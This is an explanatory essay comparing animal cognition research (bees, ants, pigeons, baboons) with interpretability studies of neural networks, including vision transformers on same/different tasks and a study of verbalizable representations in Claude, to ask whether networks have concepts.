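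This answers the objection that the word adds nothing, but researchers would still need a way to tell when the network has misapplied the concept. People who can't define sarcasm can check whether a remark was sarcastic by asking the speaker what he meant. If AlphaZero loses from a position in which the unnamed direction is active, it may have misapplied the concept, or it may have applied it correctly and overestimated its importance. Researchers can't tell which without an independent way of knowing which positions the concept covers.

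## How do networks compare with animals that solve new problems without language?

Researchers can't ask AlphaZero what an unnamed direction in its activations means, just as they can't ask an animal how it solved a new problem. Philosophers have long argued about what would justify saying that an animal without language has concepts, and most of their conditions apply to networks with little change.

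### Positions on thought without language

Donald Davidson held that a creature without language has no beliefs or concepts. In *Rational Animals* (1982), he borrows a story about a dog that chases a cat and barks up an oak, although the cat has gone up a maple. It seems natural to say that the dog believes the cat is in the oak. Davidson asks whether the dog also believes the cat is in the oldest tree in sight, if the oak happens to be that tree. He thought that a belief about a tree requires many other beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and have leaves, and he doubted that anything a dog does could show that it has them.

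Davidson's main argument is that a creature with beliefs must understand that a belief can be false, and that it can learn this only by using language to compare its view with someone else's. The first claim is a strong one, since a dog that finds no cat in the oak can start looking elsewhere without having any thoughts about its own beliefs. Davidson's view doesn't automatically favour language models, because he thought that words get their content partly from speakers' shared contact with the things around them.

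Gareth Evans, who proposed the Generality Constraint, allowed that information can guide a creature that has no concepts. When someone hears a sound to the left and turns towards it, their perception has a content (that the sound came from the left), but a creature can have the same perception without the concepts needed to express that content. Philosophers call this non-conceptual content. In *Thinking without Words* (2003), José Luis Bermúdez goes further, arguing that some animals have real thoughts about particular things and that these thoughts explain their behaviour, but that only language users can think about thoughts. An animal might therefore represent a lion as absent from a watering hole without having a general concept of "not".

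Colin Allen and Marc Hauser proposed in 1991 that scientists could test animals for concepts. In their example, an ant that carries dead nestmates out of the nest fails the test because it is responding to oleic acid, which dead ants give off. It will also carry out a live ant that an experimenter has dabbed with the acid. An animal with a concept of death would draw on several kinds of evidence and use what it learned in several kinds of behaviour. Allen and Hauser suggested playing monkeys the recorded call of an infant that had died, to see whether the mother's response had changed.

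Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels (2007) added that an animal must represent a property separately from the object that has it, and as one of a family of properties, such as red as one of the colours. They thought that Alex, a grey parrot trained by Irene Pepperberg, met this condition. When Alex saw two objects and heard the question "What's same?", he could answer with the word for colour, shape or material. But he had learned those words from people, so his case is weaker evidence about animals without such training.

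Elisabeth Camp treats concepts as a matter of degree. A creature is closer to conceptual thought the more freely it can recombine its representations and the less it depends on what is in front of it. Peter Carruthers argued in 2009 that even bees have concepts. He thinks the Generality Constraint is too strict and that each concept needs to combine with only some others. A bee can represent nectar, water or a possible nest site as lying in a certain direction at a certain distance, and use that information to fly there or to direct other bees by dancing.

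### Finding the way home

A desert ant may wander a long way in search of food and then walk almost straight back to its nest, from a place it has never visited before. It does this by path integration, which means keeping a running total of its movements:

home vector = −(***d***₁ + ***d***₂ + … + ***d***ₙ)

Each ***d*** is one stretch of the journey, with a length and a direction. If the ant has walked 30 metres east and then 40 metres north, its nest is 50 metres away, roughly to the south-west. The sum is right for any route, so the ant doesn't need to have been to the place where it ends up before.

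The ant's running total meets several conditions for a representation. It carries information about the nest, the ant uses it, and it can be wrong. If an experimenter picks up an ant that is about to go home and puts it down somewhere else, the ant walks the direction and distance that would have taken it home from the original spot, then searches for the nest in the wrong place.

On the stricter views, the ant's running total is not a concept. For Evans, an ant with a concept of being 50 metres away would have to be able to think of other things as being 50 metres away. For Camp, it would have to be able to consider how far the nest is from a place where the ant isn't. The ant seems to use the running total only to get home from where it is now. The circular mechanism for modular addition was likewise useful only within one task, though it was general there. A single procedure can therefore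 succeed in an enormous number of new cases without the recombination these philosophers require.

### Same and different in honeybees

A better test is whether an animal or network can judge that two things are the same. This relation doesn't depend on what either thing looks like, so memorising the training items shouldn't be enough to succeed with new ones. Researchers have given versions of this task to insects, birds, monkeys and networks.

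*Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees* (Giurfa, 2021) reviews a line of experiments that began with a 2001 study by Giurfa and his colleagues. Each bee flew past a sample, such as a blue disc, into a Y-shaped maze with a blue disc in one arm and a yellow disc in the other. Only the matching arm held sugar water. After 60 trials, the researchers replaced the colours with new black-and-white stripes, and the bees tended to choose the stripes that matched. Bees trained on stripes did the same with colours, and transfer also occurred between smells and colours. Other bees learned to choose the arm that did not match.

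*Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network inspired by the insect brain* (Cope, Vasilaki and colleagues, 2018) reports that bees were right about 75% of the time, both with familiar stimuli and in transfer tests with new ones. The bees got no reward during the transfer tests, so they couldn't have learned the right answers there.

Critics have suggested that the bees were showing flower constancy, their habit of returning to the kind of flower that last fed them. Giurfa replies that this habit depends on a reward from that flower, and the sample in the maze never gave one. The habit would also lead bees to the wrong arm when they had to choose the non-matching one.

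Cope and colleagues offer a simpler mechanism that does explain the transfer. Some cells in the bee's mushroom bodies, the parts of its brain most involved in learning, respond up to 50% less to a stimulus the bee has just encountered. In the team's computer model, a second group of neurons becomes active only when these cells respond strongly, meaning the stimulus is new. Reward changes the connections between this second group and the neurons that make the bee go forward, so the model learns either to approach new stimuli or to avoid them. Because any repeated stimulus produces a weak response, the rule works immediately for stripes, colours or smells. The model learned about as fast as real bees and transferred about as well, but it failed when the researchers stopped those connections from changing.

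If bees do work this way, a weak response is a reliable sign that something has just been repeated, so their cue isn't a shortcut like the water in the bird photographs. But it would let a bee do very little of what people can do with the idea of sameness. The bee would have to look at two new things one after the other to tell that they match, and the effect wears off after some minutes.

One of Giurfa's examples is hard to explain in this way. Bees trained to match displays by the number of items, two or three, still chose the right number when the new items had different colours, shapes and positions. The correct display looked unlike the sample, so a response to repeated appearances would not have helped. The cells would have to adapt to the number itself. Giurfa concludes that bees use concepts, whatever those concepts turn out to be, and he welcomes a model of the mushroom bodies as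 a clue to how they do it. Evans would have seen the same model as a reason to doubt that bees use concepts.

### Pigeons, baboons and the amount of variety

Pigeons and baboons have done a version of the same-different task in which all the icons are visible at once. Young and Wasserman's *Simultaneous Same-Different Discrimination* describes training pigeons to tell displays of 16 identical icons from displays of 16 different ones. In Wasserman, Fagot and Young's *Same-different conceptualization by baboons (Papio papio)*, six baboons trained on the same kind of display still responded correctly when all the icons were new.

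The researchers then mixed identical and different icons in one display. If the animals had learned that "same" means all the same, every mixed display should have counted as different. Instead, the baboons' answers depended on how varied the display was, and Wasserman and colleagues found that entropy predicted their answers better than several rival measures did. For a display of icons, entropy is

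*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …)

where each *p* is the share of the display that one kind of icon takes up. Some examples show how this differs from judging sameness:

| Display | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|
| 16 identical icons | 0 |
| 8 identical icons and 8 that are all different | 2.5 |
| 16 different icons | 4 |
| 2 identical icons | 0 |
| 2 different icons | 1 |

Measured by entropy, a pair of different icons is closer to 16 identical icons than to 16 different ones. An animal that responds to variety should therefore have trouble with small displays, and pigeons did get worse as the number of icons fell. In *Variations on variability*, Castro and Wasserman changed the variety of displays by different means, which should make no difference if only the amount of variety matters. Entropy explained much of their pigeons' behavior but not all of it. People's responses also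 vary with the amount of variety in such displays, so sensitivity to variety doesn't rule out having the concept as well.

Two baboons also passed a test that looks much harder, because it seems to require comparing one relation with another. Fagot, Wasserman and Young (2001) showed them a sample display of pictures that were either all the same or all different. The baboons had to choose the display with the same relation among its pictures, although it shared no pictures with the sample. But an animal could pass by choosing whichever display was about as varied as the sample, and further experiments again suggested that entropy was important.

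Katz, Wright and Bodily argue in *Issues in the Comparative Cognition of Abstract-Concept Learning* that we cannot say definitively which species can learn abstract concepts without considering the animals' learning strategy and the test procedure. The pigeon results support this. A transfer test with 16 new icons alone would have led researchers to conclude that pigeons fully grasped the concept of sameness. Only the mixed and smaller displays revealed how much the pigeons relied on variety.

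### Same and different in vision networks

Until recently, networks did poorly at judging whether things are the same or different. Most of the early studies used convolutional networks, which analyse a picture by combining information from small neighbouring patches. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) describes a study in which such networks did well on shapes like those in their training but much worse on other kinds. Some researchers concluded that these networks might be unable to learn the relation in general form. The 2025 paper argues that they can learn it if they train on many small tasks, as Lake and Baroni's network did.

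Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, got the best results from a vision transformer, a network that can compare any two parts of a picture directly. It had already learned to match pictures with captions as part of CLIP. They trained it further on 6,400 pictures, each of which showed two objects of one kind, and tested it on all four kinds. The test objects were always new, and guessing would score 50%:

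| Objects in training | Tested on squiggles | Tested on handwritten characters | Tested on coloured shapes | Tested on photographed objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6% | 97.7% | 99.1% | 96.7% |
| Handwritten characters | 55.3% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 91.2% |
| Coloured shapes | 50.0% | 55.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Photographed objects | 50.0% | 68.0% | 99.8% | 100% |

A network trained on squiggles, which differ only in shape, could tell whether almost any two images were the same. One trained on coloured shapes was perfect on photographs but no better than chance on squiggles, evidently because it had learned to rely on colour and texture. When two shapes differed but had the same colour and texture, a network trained on coloured shapes classified them as the same 89% of the time, compared with 2% for a network trained on plain grey versions of those shapes.

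These are medians of five training runs, and one of the five runs on squiggles transferred much less well. Tartaglini and colleagues also tested the networks on realistic scenes of objects on a table, where two copies of an object could differ in lighting and rotation, so checking whether pixels matched was not enough. The CLIP transformers were right 80% to 90% of the time without any training on such scenes.

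This transfer test is at least as good as the evidence from bees. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) then changed what the network represented without changing the picture, which nobody can do with a bee. Each picture showed two objects, each with one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours. Using distributed alignment search, the researchers found separate directions for shape and colour in the network's early layers. Suppose the network answered "different" for a picture of a red square and a blue square. When the researchers replaced only the colour of one object in the activations with the colour of the other, the network tended to answer "same".

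They then edited the network's activations to include colours it had never computed from a picture. They gave both objects the same invented colour and checked whether the answer changed to "same". This worked well when they made the new colour by adding two familiar ones, less well when they blended two, and not at all when they used random numbers. A general test of whether any two states match would have worked with random numbers too. So the comparison extends to new colours, but only if the network represents them in roughly the way it represents familiar ones.

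Lepori and colleagues also trained networks on the kind of test that Fagot and colleagues gave to baboons. Each picture had two pairs of objects, and the network had to say whether both pairs showed the same relation. Children under six find this difficult, but two of the pretrained transformers were at least 97% accurate. In the CLIP transformer, attention went first to parts of the same object, then to the other object in the pair, and then to the other pair, as the task requires. Attention patterns alone can mislead, as the experiments on parentheses showed. But another pretrained network without this sequence did not learn the task in the same orderly way, and Lepori and colleagues report that to learn the harder task, networks needed both a stage that represents objects and a stage that compares them.

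The pigeon experiments suggest a test that these networks have not been given. When a picture contains only two objects, "the same" and "not varied" always go together. The interventions don't separate them either, because giving two objects the same colour also makes the picture less varied. Displays that mix identical and different objects would show whether the network's answers shift gradually with entropy, as the baboons' answers do.

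### Language without a body

Animals have bodies and senses but no language, whereas a language model has at least the outward form of language but no body. In *Distinctively Human*, the philosopher Sarah Fisher argues that language models lack concepts. She relies on Shea's account, on which a concept is a label that gives access to stored sensory and motor information. In her example, a person deciding whether to plant lavender by the front door can imagine how the plant would look and how the bees would sound, and can reach a decision without first putting any of this into statements. Fisher thinks a language model can't simulate seeing, smelling or picking lavender because it can't do any of these things.

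She adds that these models seem to have nothing like a long-term memory for facts about lavender, because they only compute a probable continuation of the text. She leaves open whether they can reason abstractly.

The point about memory is weaker than the point about the senses. A model could retrieve stored facts to compute a probable continuation, and the argument comes close to the redescription fallacy. The point about the senses doesn't apply equally to every model. Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, connects visual and verbal information.

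Fisher could reply that Shea's account requires a model to simulate, as in the example of fitting a chair into a car, and not just to receive pictures. A model that takes pictures as input may still answer the question about the chair entirely from what people have written about chairs and cars. Researchers could test this by asking it text-only questions whose answers depend on how things look, and checking whether its answers change when they alter the states it normally forms while processing pictures. A model that also generates pictures would be a more promising candidate for simulation, particularly if it used a picture it had made to work out its next step.

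Fisher also needs to specify how many senses are enough. Someone who has never been able to smell can still have a concept of lavender, and so can someone who has never picked it. If vision alone is enough, some models may already have part of what Fisher requires. If a concept also requires movement and feeling, no current chatbot has one, but then the reason has less to do with abstract thought than with the kinds of information the concept gives access to.

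### Representations that a model can put into words

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which divides a model's representations in a way that recalls the old debate about animals. The researchers looked for states that dispose a model to say a particular word, either now or later. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations would affect the final layer, and averaged the result over many positions in a thousand texts:

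*J* = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*_layer

Multiplying a layer's activations by *J*, and then by the weights that turn final activations into words, gives a score for every token. If "spider" scores highly, the activations tend to lead to the word "spider" in many contexts, even if the model isn't about to output it here. The researchers call the states they find this way the J-space. It typically holds about 25 active tokens at a time and accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

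The researchers mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8", and "spider" appears in its J-space although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". Such swaps produced the expected new answer in 70% of 50 similar questions. This is also evidence against Fisher's point about memory, because the model seems to use its state for an animal to retrieve a fact about that animal.

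Some internal states worked in many different operations. Replacing the state for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to those for China. Across 16 operations on countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and stronger swaps worked in 101. They worked best for countries and badly for numbers.

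To check whether these states were special, the researchers split the model's representation of an unspoken intermediate step, such as the spider, into the part inside the J-space and the rest. Swapping the part inside the J-space changed the answer as expected in 61% of cases. Swapping the rest, which was much larger, did so in 28% of cases, and in 6% when the researchers also prevented it from altering the J-space in later layers.

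The clearest division appeared when the model used one piece of information in several ways. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then identified the passage as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the text.

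An experiment on line lengths gave a similar result. To break lines in the right place, a model must track how many characters it has written, but no such number appeared in the J-space while Claude did this. When the researchers asked how long a line was, the number did appear, and changing it changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same change had no effect on where Claude broke its lines.

### Does the division match conceptual and non-conceptual content?

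The best parallel is between the model's character count and the ant's running total. While the model is breaking lines, the count guides its output but isn't available for other purposes, much as the running total guides the ant's walk home. When a question requires the number, the model can report it or work out the first letter of the number's name, but as far as anyone knows, the ant can't do anything similar with its total.

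The parallel is less convincing for Spanish. Something outside the J-space kept the model writing in Spanish, and it must have affected both grammar and vocabulary across a vast range of sentences. It may well satisfy the same-tracking condition. If so, on some accounts it would be wrong to call it "non-conceptual", even though the model couldn't use it to answer a question about which language it was reading.

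Another problem is that the method selects states by their connection to words. A similar search in a bee would find nothing, but that wouldn't show that bees have no concepts unless Davidson was already right that concepts require language. Even in a language model, the search can miss concepts that have no single-token name. The researchers also acknowledge that the method treats the J-space as an unordered collection, so it can show that "spider" and "legs" are both active but not how the model relates them. But Evans's condition concerns whole thoughts, which depend on what the thinker applies to what.

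The study concerns conscious access, meaning the availability of information for reasoning and report, and leaves open whether models have experiences. In comments that Anthropic invited (*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of consciousness behind the study, see close parallels between the theory and the results. But they advise caution because the model has no body and no lasting memory of events, which are nearly the same gaps that Fisher pointed out. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda also repeated some of the experiments on another company's open model, which makes it less likely that the results are peculiar to Claude.

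The study suggests that these states may be tied to words because a language model can act only by producing tokens, so a format close to words is convenient for passing results between its parts. The researchers predict that image-generating models could develop a visual counterpart. Finding one would weaken Fisher's argument considerably, particularly if the model used it to answer questions about how things would look.

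### An unfamiliar pattern of success and failure

*How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), a talk posted in January, starts from the methods scientists developed to study animals, infants and people with brain injuries. It argues that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any naturally intelligent system. It also suggests that these patterns point to parts of human cognition that earlier work overlooked and that may be essential to what people mean by "concept".

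GPT-4o could explain a rhyme scheme but failed to follow it. The vision transformer trained on coloured shapes never made a mistake on photographed objects but did no better than guessing on squiggles. It is hard to think of an animal that would behave that way after learning to compare things.

An unfamiliar pattern of failures is better evidence that a model's concepts differ from ours than that it has none. People would not have predicted that pigeons find 16 icons easier to compare than two, but the discovery that pigeons rely on variety explained why. A similar discovery may explain the patterns we see in models. If having a concept required failing in the ways that people fail, most animals would not qualify either.

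### Where the comparison breaks down

Differences in training make it difficult to compare the achievements of bees, infants and networks. The bees had 60 trials, and Tartaglini and colleagues report that infants can generalise the relation from fewer than ten examples. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned pictures and then on 6,400 pictures of squiggles. A transformer of the same type that started from random weights did no better than chance on new squiggles after training on the same 6,400 pictures.

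The difference is somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because animals don't start from nothing either. Giurfa's bees were experienced foragers, and nobody could control what they had learned outdoors. Evolution had also shaped their brains for recognising flowers and landmarks. But a bee had probably never had to match a stripe to a stripe for sugar, and it is much harder to say what was new to CLIP. Tartaglini and colleagues point out that its training captions may have included words such as "same" and "two of". If those words helped it separate matching from non-matching objects, CLIP isn't a good example of success without language, even though its answers contain no words.

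Researchers also hold bees and networks to different standards. They count bees that are right 75% of the time as having learned the relation, but would regard a network with that score as unreliable. The bees also had to remember the sample as they flew into the maze, whereas the network received both objects together. Its score therefore doesn't measure memory, and some of the bees' mistakes may have come from forgetting the sample rather than failing to grasp the relation.

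Researchers know much more about what happens inside the networks than inside the animals. Cope and colleagues showed that a response to novelty could produce the bees' results, but not that bees use it. In monkeys, the activity of some neurons in the prefrontal cortex correlates with success on sameness tasks, which is the kind of evidence a probe provides. Lepori and colleagues swapped representations of colours in a network, but nobody has replaced a bee's representation of blue with one of yellow and seen it choose the other arm. Anyone who credits bees with a concept of sameness because of their transfer tests should therefore credit the network trained on squiggles with one too, or explain what further evidence the bees' behaviour provides.
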